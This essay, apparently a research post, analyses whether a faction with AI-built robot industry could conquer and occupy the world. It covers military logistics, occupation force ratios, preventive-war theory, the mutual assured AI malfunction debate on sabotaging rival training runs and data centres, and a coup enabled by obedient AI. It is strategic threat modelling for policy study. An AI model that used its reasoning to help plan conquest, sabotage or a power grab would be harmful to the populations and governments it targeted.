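A faction that survived those first doublings and dealt with its rivals' nuclear weapons would still have most of its robots and factories at home. R compares what each side owns, wherever it is. Conquering the planet also depends on how much of that strength the faction can send thousands of miles away and how long it can keep it there.

### How distance reduces strength

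A country's usable military power declines with distance from home, which the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. He imagined two countries at the ends of a line, each getting weaker as its forces moved towards the other. As Demarest, Welch and Bartles explain in *Risk Distance* (2016), there is usually a point on the line where the two are equally strong, even if one has much more power in total. On its own side of that point, the poorer country has the advantage. The richer country avoids this only if it is still stronger when it reaches its rival's home.

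Suppose usable strength halves with each stage of distance, where a stage might be an ocean crossing or the march inland from a port. A force that starts with ten times the defender's strength has five times after one stage, 2.5 times after two and 1.25 times after three. Under Lanchester's square law, an attacker with 1.25 times the numbers and equal quality loses 40 percent of its force in winning, compared with 0.5 percent at 10 to 1. A hundredfold advantage is still 12.5 to 1 after three stages and doesn't fall to parity until the seventh.

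The halving is only an assumption. If each stage instead reduced the advantage by 10 percent, a tenfold advantage would still be 7.3-fold after three stages. Boulding later argued that cheaper transport and longer-range missiles had made distance less important. His argument applies more to destroying things than to holding them, since a missile can hit a bridge from another continent but can't guard it.

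Costs in Afghanistan suggest that the gradient can still be steep. Demarest and his co-authors recall from an office discussion that an American soldier's lunch in one remote district cost about $130, though they have no written source for the figure. They guess that a Taliban fighter's lunch cost $10. If everything had cost the Americans 13 times as much to supply, they could have spent ten times as much as the Taliban and still had less.

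Boulding concluded that the United States would gain more by stationing forces in Europe than by adding to its total power. If strength halves with each stage of distance, starting one stage closer is worth as much as doubling the whole economy. But host countries can refuse access, as Turkey did in 2003 when it didn't let American army units cross its territory into northern Iraq. A faction that planned to conquer everyone would have few willing hosts and might have to capture its bases.

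Producing weapons abroad could flatten the gradient further. In the halving example, only an eighth of what the faction sends from home remains usable after three stages. A captured industrial region with a tenth of the home country's output would therefore supply almost as much usable force nearby as all the factories at home. If robots could build more factories there, the region would soon supply more. Starting production would be hard because the defenders could wreck their plants before losing them, and new plants would probably need chips from home for years.

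### Ships and build-up times

The Gulf War gives an idea of what it takes to move a large modern army. According to USTRANSCOM, the American military's transport command, it took about seven months in 1990 and 1991 to move some 504,000 people, 6.1 million tons of petroleum products and 3.7 million tons of dry cargo to the Gulf region. That is about 19 tons per person, including 7 tons of dry cargo. The average sea voyage was nearly 8,700 miles, according to GulfLINK, a US Defense Department website on the war.

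The United States also had a lot of help. It chartered 117 foreign ships from 34 countries, according to Government Executive's *In Transit* (2002). Saudi Arabia provided ports and airfields, and Iraq made little attempt to stop the build-up.

The build-up for the 2003 invasion was shorter, partly because the United States already kept equipment for two army brigades in Kuwait and Qatar. Sea History (2005) reports that the Military Sealift Command delivered 25.9 million square feet of cargo between January and May, roughly 100 loads for the largest American vehicle carriers. In March, when the invasion began, 167 of the command's 214 active ships were supporting it.

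The Congressional Budget Office's *Options for Strategic Military Transportation Systems* (2005) estimated how fast the United States could move forces to the Persian Gulf or Indian Ocean if the ports and airfields there were good. Aircraft would start arriving within a day or two, but a C-17 transport carries only about 45 tons on an average flight. Ships already loaded and waiting in the region would start arriving on day 6, the fastest ships from the United States around day 21, and slower ones around day 35. Over the first 60 days, deliveries would average about 30,000 tons a day.

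That capacity is tiny compared with what world conquest might require. If the faction sent 160 million occupiers, a figure explained below, with as much dry cargo per head as in 1991, the cargo would weigh nearly 1.2 billion tons. Moving it at 30,000 tons a day would take more than a century. But the world's merchant ships already carry about ten times that much, 12 billion tons, every year. The Congressional Budget Office put American spending on all long-distance military transport at about $12 billion a year. If capacity rose in proportion to spending, spending a hundred times as much would deliver the cargo in about 13 months, for well under 1 percent of the output of an economy 30 times the size of America's.

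Money would therefore not be the main obstacle for a faction that had already grown that much. The United States, however, would start far short of the shipping it needed. Lopez (2025) reports that the median age of the 46 vehicle carriers in the country's reserve fleet is 47 years. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Navy had extended the service life of only six of the 31 older ships it planned to keep running. China is much better placed because it builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while the United States builds well under 1 percent.

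Rivals would also attack the ships. A single torpedo can destroy thousands of robots aboard one ship, whereas a robot army on land can spread out and hide. Ships that got through would need somewhere to unload, and a defender could demolish its own ports. The Congressional Budget Office considered airships that could each carry 500 tons without needing an airfield, but nobody had demonstrated the design at that size, and a large, slow airship is an easy target.

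### What a force uses up

Fuel makes up most of the weight. *Petroleum Operations in the Gulf War* (Thomas, 1993) puts American consumption in the region at slightly less than 2 billion gallons over eight months, or about 8.5 million a day. For half a million troops, that is 17 gallons, or about 50 kilograms, per person per day. On the most demanding day, the army had to distribute 18 million gallons. General Patton's Third Army used about 400,000 gallons a day in the Second World War, while the Third Army of 1991 used 2.4 million during the ground campaign.

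Other estimates differ because they count different things. StrategyPage's *Fuel Consumption Per Soldier Since World War II* gives about 10 gallons per soldier per day for ground forces in 1991 and 15 in Afghanistan. Oil Change International's *Iraq war fuel costs soar* gives 27 gallons for the later war in Iraq, but its monthly total works out to only about 11 gallons per soldier per day for a force of 150,000. At any of these rates, a soldier's share of the fuel weighs many times as much as the soldier's food.

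In 1991 much of this fuel came from nearby. Thomas, an American officer, writes that the military had full use of three of the world's largest refineries and diverted almost 2,500 local tanker trucks to its own use. An invader of a hostile country would have to bring its own trucks, and the refineries might be on fire.

Armies usually use fewer tonnes of munitions than of fuel. An artillery shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so firing 10,000 a day, as Russia has often done in Ukraine, takes about 450 tonnes of shells. American forces in 1991 used about 26,000 tonnes of fuel a day. But a shortage of either can stop an advance. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many units of the American 3rd Infantry Division ran dangerously low on ammunition, fuel and water, according to the division's report, which StrategyPage reproduces.

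Part of the problem was a lack of information. Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003) reports that the division's supply staff couldn't track combat units or stay in contact with them, so they had trouble anticipating what the units needed. AI should help a great deal, because machines can continuously transmit their fuel and ammunition levels, provided the enemy can't jam their communications.

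### What robots remove and what they add

Robots don't need food, but that would barely reduce the weight of supplies an army has to move. Defense Media Network reports that the army's support command in the Gulf handled 7 million tons of supplies and served at least 52 million meals. Assuming a generous kilogram per meal, food made up less than 1 percent of that weight. Replacing soldiers with robots would save more by removing the need for drinking water, tents, hospitals and evacuation by helicopter.

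The largest saving may come from ending troop rotation. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, calculates that an army using six-month tours needs five soldiers in total for each one abroad to give them two years at home between tours, or three to give them one year. Robots don't need time at home, so the faction could send nearly all of them abroad.

Robots would need power instead of food. According to their manufacturers, Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours per charge and Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot for about 90 minutes. Some newer humanoids can change their own batteries, but this helps only if charged batteries are nearby.

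A robot that used 500 watts around the clock would need 12 kilowatt-hours a day. Storing that much energy would take nearly 50 kilograms of lithium batteries, but a diesel generator could recharge them with about 3 kilograms of fuel. Robots could also use the local grid or solar panels. A robot guarding a city might therefore need much less fuel than a soldier's share in 1991. This comparison understates a robot army's fuel needs, because most of the fuel in 1991 went to aircraft and vehicles, and a robot army would still need many of those.

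The labour needed for maintenance depends on how often the robots break down. If 160 million robots each worked 16 hours a day and broke down once every 1,000 working hours, about 2.6 million would need repair every day. If each repair took ten hours of robot labour, 1.6 million robots could do the work, equal to 1 percent of the force. But if the robots broke down every 20 hours, repairs would occupy another 80 million. Dust, rain and sabotage could cause breakdowns to increase this much, and there is little public evidence about how well humanoids withstand any of them.

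Ukraine has the most experience of using ground robots in a major war. Most of its robots carry supplies to the front or bring back the wounded, and people usually drive them remotely. One Ukrainian unit has reported that a robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with crews servicing it about every two days. This shows that a robot can hold ground if people nearby keep it supplied, but not that robots can search houses, question residents or keep themselves running for months. Mud, lost radio links and enemy drones stop many ground robots.

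Robots need either reliable links for remote control or the ability to act on their own. Either way, an army of identical robots could share a software flaw, and an enemy that found it might disable or take over a whole garrison at once. A faction could reduce this risk by using several designs and limiting what any one command could do, though this would make its forces somewhat less efficient.

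### How many occupiers the world would need

The forum commenter who gave the 10-to-100 figure wanted enough robot troops to occupy all the land, but military planners usually start from population. Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, argues that the number of soldiers required has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force protects and controls the population. His cases vary widely, and he calls them suggestive. The table applies some of his ratios, which include local police, to the roughly 8 billion people outside the United States, and counts doublings from 100,000 capable robots.

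| Security personnel per 1,000 people | Case | Force for 8 billion people | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | American zone of Germany after its surrender | 18 million | 7.5 |
| 5.7 | Punjab, India, during the Sikh insurgency | 46 million | 8.8 |
| 6.6 | Dominican Republic, 1965 | 53 million | 9.0 |
| 20 | Malaya in the 1950s; Northern Ireland | 160 million | 10.6 |

The highest ratio became a rule of thumb. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that in 2003 Quinlivan used 20 per 1,000 to estimate that stabilising 25 million Iraqis would take 500,000 foreign troops. The United States sent far fewer, and a long insurgency followed. One case can't establish a threshold, though many people took this one as confirmation of the rule. American, allied and Iraqi forces together reached about 20 per 1,000 at the peak of the American surge in 2007, and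 violence later fell sharply, though other things had also changed.

The evidence for any exact ratio is weak. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, says the rule of 20 rests on questionable assumptions. An article from the US Army's Center for Army Analysis points out that only six of the 15 cases Quinlivan and McGrath studied were counterinsurgencies. Three were peaceful occupations of defeated countries, and the other six were peacekeeping, humanitarian or similar operations. Averaging the force that patrolled a defeated Germany with the force that fought guerrillas in Malaya makes little sense.

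The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested such rules in 2011 on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Larger forces tended to do somewhat better, but he found no support for the usual thresholds. A separate statistical estimate for the American military puts the chance of success at 50 percent with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and 75 percent with 40. On that estimate, occupying the whole world with 320 million troops, or 40 per 1,000 residents, would still have a one-in-four chance of failure if it were a single campaign. It would take hundreds of campaigns, and some would probably fail.

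This uncertainty matters less to a faction whose robots multiply quickly than to an ordinary army. Going from 2.2 to 40 per 1,000 takes only 4.2 more doublings, or about four years if the stock doubles yearly and about one year if it doubles every three months. Growing from 100,000 to 160 million robots would take nearly 11 years if the stock doubled yearly and 32 years if it doubled every three years.

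By the time a faction had an R of 10, it could probably spare enough robots to occupy the world. If the American economy grew 30-fold by replacing workers with machines, the machines would do the work of about 5 billion of today's workers. An occupying force of 160 million robots would equal about 3 percent of that workforce, or 6 percent of the robots if half the work were mental and needed no bodies. At $40,000 each, the occupying robots would cost $6.4 trillion, less than 1 percent of the larger economy's yearly output. A faction that tried to occupy the world before growing would have to spend a fifth of today's American GDP on robots that don't yet work well enough.

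An occupying force might also need fewer robots than people because robots can work longer hours. Quinlivan's ratios count everyone in the force, on or off duty. A police officer on a 40-hour week is on duty about a quarter of the time, and a soldier on 12-hour shifts half the time. If a robot could be on duty two-thirds of the time, between 57 and 120 million robots would provide the same hours as 160 million people on those schedules. This assumes that a robot is as useful per hour as a person, which is doubtful for work that depends on winning people's trust.

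### Surveillance and automated policing

AI could monitor every camera and call and flag people who met suspicious contacts, work that once took huge numbers of informers and clerks. If this let the faction police hostile countries with as few occupiers per resident as were enough in occupied Germany, it would need nearly 90 percent fewer occupiers than the rule of 20 implies.

So far, governments have mostly used surveillance to supplement large police forces, not to replace them. In Xinjiang, where China has built perhaps its most intensive surveillance system, the authorities advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in the year after August 2016. That is about four for every 1,000 residents, in addition to the police already there. However, the system predates today's AI, and machines could now do much of the new staff's work, such as checking identity documents.

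The faction would also have to arrest the opponents it identified. Quinlivan notes that the densely packed settlements on the edges of large cities are extremely difficult to patrol. Even if the faction knew exactly where to go, it would need a force close enough to respond in each settlement.

Automated defences can also fail suddenly. Israel had surrounded Gaza with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas disabled much of this equipment in the first minutes of its attack, and Israel had too few soldiers nearby to respond. A worldwide occupier would have the same problem if it cut its garrisons to the minimum that its sensors seemed to allow.

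### Local collaborators

Past empires seldom supplied most of the occupiers themselves. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians with some 75,000 British soldiers, about 150,000 Indian soldiers and roughly a thousand senior civil servants, nearly all British. That was about one British soldier for every 4,000 people. At that ratio, 2 million robots could hold the world outside the United States. A force of 100,000 robots would need only 4.3 doublings to reach that size.

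Malaya reached Quinlivan's 20 per 1,000 in a similar way. Its full-time security force numbered about 111,000, of whom more than 71,000 were police and special constables, most of them local. Another 210,000 people belonged to a part-time Home Guard, though not all were armed or active. There were about 7 British and Commonwealth troops per 1,000 people.

The historian Ronald Robinson argued in 1972 that European empires always depended on local collaborators, and that colonial rule ended when rulers could no longer find enough of them. Collaborators wanted rewards such as land, office or protection from local enemies. A faction with ten times everyone else's resources could reward them generously. It could also promise to stay, which matters because people are reluctant to serve an occupier whose voters may bring the troops home in a few years.

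A faction might still find it harder to recruit collaborators on a world scale. Britain took over India in stages over about a century, using allies in one region to conquer the next. A faction that attacked every country within weeks would have no time to do this, and it would face modern states whose people already think of themselves as nations. If it had just fought a nuclear war, it might find few people willing to work for it.

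AI could eventually let the faction rule without local collaborators. Colonial rulers relied on local officials who knew the languages, the tax records and who was related to whom, but AI could learn much of this quickly from captured files and phones. Colonial rulers also had to avoid provoking mass strikes, because they needed the workers. If robots ran the power stations and railways, the faction would not depend on workers in this way, though people could still damage both.

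### From tribute to elimination

A faction that wanted only tribute would need other governments to believe it could and would invade, and it might have to occupy one country to convince them. Occupying a country of 50 million people at 20 robots per 1,000 residents takes a million robots, so the faction could do this far earlier than it could occupy the world. Governments elsewhere would continue to police their own people.

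Disarming rivals takes a larger force, but its size depends on the number of sites to guard rather than the number of people to control. If the faction posted 100 robots at each of 100,000 weapons plants, chip factories, ports and power stations, it would need 10 million robots. These figures are illustrative, and the true number might be several times larger because the robots would be surrounded by hostile countries that still had their own governments.

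A disarmed rival can also rearm. After the First World War, the Allies limited Germany's army and occupied only the Rhineland. Their last troops left in 1930, and Germany was rearming openly by 1935. Robot factories could make rearmament much faster. A hidden factory system that doubled every three months would grow about a thousandfold in two and a half years, so the faction would have to search large areas constantly. Keeping a rival permanently disarmed might therefore require something close to occupation.

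Ruling everyone directly could take from 2 million robots, if people collaborated as widely as in British India, to more than 300 million, if they resisted everywhere. Most of these robots would have to stay in place. The faction could conquer the world one region at a time and reuse the same combat units, but each conquered region would need its own garrison.

A faction that eliminated a population would not need a permanent garrison, but it would lose any chance of surrender or local help. It would also have to reach remote places that an occupier could ignore. Its peak force might therefore have to be as large as for conquest followed by occupation, though it would be needed for a shorter time.

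## What rivals would do before the threshold is reached

A faction that needed tens of millions of robots for conquest would have to build them while other governments watched, and it would pass through much smaller advantages on the way. If everyone else stood still, a country with a quarter of world output would reach each value of R after these times:

| R | Share of world resources | Doublings needed | Yearly doubling | Doubling every 3 months | Monthly doubling |
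|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 19 months | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 67% | 2.6 | 31 months | 8 months | 11 weeks |
| 3 | 75% | 3.2 | 38 months | 10 months | 14 weeks |
| 5 | 83% | 3.9 | 47 months | 12 months | 17 weeks |
| 10 | 91% | 4.9 | 59 months | 15 months | 21 weeks |

Rivals would have more than three years to respond as R rose from 1 to 10 if it doubled every year, but about 14 weeks if it doubled every month, which is barely enough time to negotiate an alliance.

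The original poster cited this delay in replying that the capacity for conquest would probably not appear overnight. The leader might have to defeat several states at once, and those states would act in their own interest in the meantime. If the leader tried to shorten the delay by building up its forces before it had AGI, it would only alarm them sooner. The commenter expected another world war however one analysed the problem. The poster conceded that the advantage might become unbeatable at some point after AGI, but the two disagreed mainly about what rivals could achieve before that point.

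Political scientists call this a security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up in more danger. Robot factories would make the dilemma worse because the same factory can make tractors or tanks. According to the post, a faction in the lead also has a reason to hide its progress from rivals that might attack, and this secrecy makes it harder for anyone to judge how much danger they are in.

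### When a declining rival would rather fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach a settlement is that nothing forces a rising power to keep its promises once it is much stronger, even if it sincerely promised to treat its rival well. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war for this reason even when both sides know exactly how strong each is and what each wants. A state that attacks now because it expects to be weaker later is fighting a preventive war.

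Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing resources worth 100, of which 20 are available now and 80 later. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, but each side loses 15 in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 35 to each side, and both would do better with an even split.

If the rival waits, its chance of winning falls to 20 percent. A later war over the remaining 80 would be worth only 1 to it (a fifth of 80, minus 15), so the leader would have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the leader hands over all 20 today, waiting is worth only 21 to the rival, which is less than it would get by fighting now.

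A smaller shift in power would keep the peace. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, waiting would be worth 37. The prospect of a much more destructive war would also keep the peace. If the rival's losses from a nuclear war were 60 instead of 15, fighting now would be worth −10. But a rival that expected the leader to exterminate its people might accept even those losses.

Doubt about the future also favours waiting. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a government might be unsure that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose the rival in the example expects to receive half of the later 80 if any of these fears turns out to be wrong. It should then fight only if it puts the chance that all three are right above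 64 percent. If it gives each fear an 80 percent chance, taking the others as true, the combined chance is 51 percent and it waits. At 90 percent each, the combined chance is 73 percent and it attacks, so a fairly small change in opinion could start a war.

Slow growth gives rivals more time to act, but they have less to gain by acting at any given moment, since the next small loss of power may never be worth a war. A patient leader might go from an R of 2 to an R of 10 without provoking an attack, even though its rivals would have fought to prevent a sudden jump of the same size.

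*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the other side's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. They also warn that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan and its chip plants into a war.

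The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports doubts that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but today's leaders in AI, the United States and China, both can.

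### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might be able to stop the leader without a war by sabotaging its AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will do this by default if they see a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with covert interference in the rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats to other assets. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead.

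The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, discuss which projects they would not tolerate, and allow inspections, so that sabotage doesn't come as a surprise.

Critics have asked what would trigger an attack, since AI improves in small steps, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China could say which step went too far. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say this stage would probably last for months or years before it produced superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never specified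 how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, objects that this is about as late as a rival could act. It also points out that research is being automated gradually. AI coding agents already do an important part of AI engineering, so the proposed line falls between automating much of the work and automating all of it, and a foreign government would have trouble telling whether a company had crossed it.

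*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is mainly about how well rivals can see each other's AI progress. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't measure the ability of the AI inside it, which even its developers can't fully predict. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could put its computers underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor enough for foreign spies to learn a lot. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, and without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

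Sabotage might also achieve too little. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. A company that discovers interference in a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI's analysis cites firsthand experience of tabletop exercises in which players sabotaged each other's AI projects many times, slowing the projects but never stopping them.

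If projects became well protected against covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr says he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Milder attacks are also risky, since Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that stops its AI project loses roughly what it would have lost to sabotage.

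Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does little to show that sabotage would stop a determined leader.

### From data centres to factories

The debate over MAIM is mostly about AI projects, but conquest would also require an enormous industry. Rivals could see that industry much more easily than they could judge an AI system, because mines, power stations and robot factories cover large areas. They would have a harder time destroying it. If output doubles at a constant rate, destroying half the leader's factories sets it back by one doubling time, and destroying 90 percent sets it back by 3.3 doubling times. A strike that destroyed half would gain the rivals a year if output doubled yearly but only a month if it doubled monthly, and the leader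 would have strong reason to retaliate.

The best time for sabotage is before the growth begins, when a few data centres and chip plants matter a great deal. But that is also when governments are least certain that there is anything to fear. MIRI proposes acting even earlier, by restricting advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power. This would be easier to monitor but would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race itself.

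Much of the work published in 2026 looks for alternatives to mutual threats. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one side disarm the other. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse and protect its own systems while keeping the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also RAND analysts, likewise recommend resilience over trying to win or slow the race in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement to make any state that breaks a treaty lose more than it gained by doing so.

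These proposals might make war less likely, but dispersal and protection would also make a leader harder to stop. If every country hardened its AI systems and factories, rivals would have to rely more on being able to retaliate against an attack than on preventing the leader from growing. A party that broke Manheim's agreement might be too strong to punish if it had an R of 10.

Governments don't yet seem to be preparing for either approach. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Apart from export controls, there is little public sign that either country is trying to disable the other's AI. A leader that grew quickly would benefit from this, because its rivals might not take its advantage seriously until the best time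 to respond had passed.

### Alliances, embargoes, theft and crash programmes

R is the leader's resources divided by those of everyone else combined, so it treats all the other countries as if they were fighting together. If the leader has an R of 2 and countries with half of the opposing resources stay neutral, its advantage over those still fighting is 4 to 1. Alliances are most useful early, while R is low. An alliance of every other country would match the resources of a leader with an R of 1, but would have only a tenth of the leader's resources once R reached 10.

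Mobilisation would give an alliance more time. If all its members raised military spending to Ukraine's level of 40 percent of output, they would offset four doublings of the leader's output, provided the leader kept spending the same share of its output on its military.

The leader can also recruit allies. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, discusses Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. If a country with a quarter of the world's resources recruited allies holding half of the remainder, its bloc would have an R of 1.7 before building any extra robots. Many small countries might prefer a share of the leader's wealth to a dangerous alliance against it.

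An embargo works only until the leader's factories can make all their own inputs. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A one-year delay would halve the leader's eventual R if output doubled yearly, provided rivals kept growing in the meantime. But one large supplier could ruin the embargo by refusing to join, and the leader would have a strong incentive to find substitutes. In RAND's simulations, restrictions also worked much better when AI progress wasn't reinforcing itself.

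Stealing the leader's AI could be faster than developing a rival system. An AI model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one today. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that theft is a kind of attack on the leader's position, because it narrows the gap. But factories are harder to copy than files. If both sides began with the same number of robots and the leader had since doubled its robots four times, a rival that stole its AI would still have only a sixteenth as many.

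A crash programme could also take too long. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a rival that took four years to catch up in AI would be four doublings behind even if the number of robots doubled only once a year. A rival might catch up faster in AI, because AI companies publish a great deal and have weak security. If it was already far behind in industry, building more nuclear missiles would probably be a better use of its money, since stopping them might cost the leader much more than they cost to build.

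### Buying the rivals off

A leader could also share its gains. If a country started with a quarter of world output and reached an R of 10, it could double everyone else's income by giving away a tenth of its own. Measured by resources after the transfer, R would fall from 10 to 4.5, and the leader would still be 27 times as rich as when it started.

Almost any rival would gain more from a deal in which the leader pays it than from a war. Such a deal faces the commitment problem that Fearon identified, because the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough. Patell and Guest point out that ordinary penalties for breaking promises may be too small. A ruler who expects to dominate the world permanently may not care much about a damaged reputation, and a financial penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a much larger economy.

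Transfers of robots and factories would be more convincing than yearly payments because rivals could use them to produce more on their own. The transfers would also help rivals catch up, so the leader would have to give up much of its chance of conquest. The leader has the most reason to agree while rivals can still harm it. Rivals that wait until R reaches 10 may have only nuclear weapons left to bargain with.

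### Whether the leader would attack

Rivals have less to fear if the leader does not want to conquer them. However, the forum commenter thought that a leader with a large but temporary advantage would have to attack. In Fearon's terms, a leader that expects to lose its advantage is itself a declining power.

The risk of war is harder to judge when a lead is temporary than when it is permanent. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect the lead to end have less reason to start a war, because the leader only has to restrain itself until they catch up. But the same expectation might make the leader less willing to wait. Peace would then depend on whether the leader trusted its rivals to behave well once they caught up.

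The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who favour a race with China what they would do after winning it. In the essay's scenario, the United States gets AGI a year before China, which then starts its own crash programme. The United States could spend the year hacking Chinese AI projects, bombing them, or sharing its technology to buy China off. It could also do nothing except enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Gwern suspects governments would choose whatever was easiest, and asks what the point of winning would then be.

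The United States faced a similar question between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an immediate attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening it with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed such controls and offered to give up its own bombs once they were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme first and trust the Americans to follow, and it refused. The United States did not attack before its monopoly ended.

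The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which is good evidence that a government may not use a temporary lead even when it knows that a hostile rival is trying to catch up. It is weaker evidence about a faction with an R of 10. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe. Americans had also just fought a long war and wanted their soldiers home. Nobody can tell how American leaders would have behaved if they could have conquered the Soviet Union quickly without losing any soldiers.

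A rich leader would gain little wealth from conquest relative to what it already had. With an R of 10, seizing everything everyone else owned would increase its resources by only 10 percent. If its economy doubled every year, it would grow that much in about seven weeks. With an R of 1, conquest would double its resources, which is equal to a year of growth. Greed is therefore a stronger motive for war when the sides are evenly matched than when one is far ahead.

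Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that rapid growth could promote peace by making scarcity less of a source of conflict. But land and sunlight don't grow with the economy. The rest of the world has about 15 times as much land as the United States, so a leader running out of room at home might want its neighbours' territory even if their factories were worth almost nothing to it. Expansion into space could relieve that pressure or create a new source of conflict.

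A leader could also still fear its rivals after it no longer wanted their wealth. A hundredfold advantage doesn't remove the danger from a rival's nuclear missiles, and a rival that may soon have its own robot factories is a greater threat than its current output alone would make it. A leader that cared mainly about safety might want to disarm such a rival without wanting to govern its people.

### A coup in the leading state

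Rivals may tolerate a leader because they trust its present government, but new people can take power, and those already in power can become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A promise made sincerely when R is 2 might therefore not hold once R reaches 10.

Voters, courts, legislatures and officers who might refuse to start a war all restrain an elected government to some extent, but a small group that seized power with the help of obedient AI could ignore most of them. It would inherit the factories, robots and nuclear weapons of a state that others had allowed to grow because they didn't expect it to attack. Even a small yearly risk of such a coup could matter to rivals deciding how far to let the leader grow, since a 2 percent chance each year would mean about an 18 percent chance over ten years.

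The new rulers might be too busy securing their position at home to start a foreign war. But they might also fear that other countries would help their domestic opponents, which would give them a reason to attack that the previous government didn't have. Rivals would have to decide quickly whether to strike during the confusion, with even less idea of the leader's intentions than before.

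## Whether a smaller advantage could be enough

Rivals that wait for a leader to approach an R of 10 might act too late if a much smaller advantage is enough. Some writers doubt that conquest requires any particular ratio of resources. They point to the early 1500s, when small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese seized large parts of the world.

### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020) compares three of these campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and overthrew the Aztec Empire, which had several million people, within about two years. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the even larger Inca Empire, captured the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a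 thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with a tiny share of the world's resources and only a modest lead in technology. He isn't a historian and based the first version of his argument mostly on Wikipedia, but he still held this view after reading three long histories.

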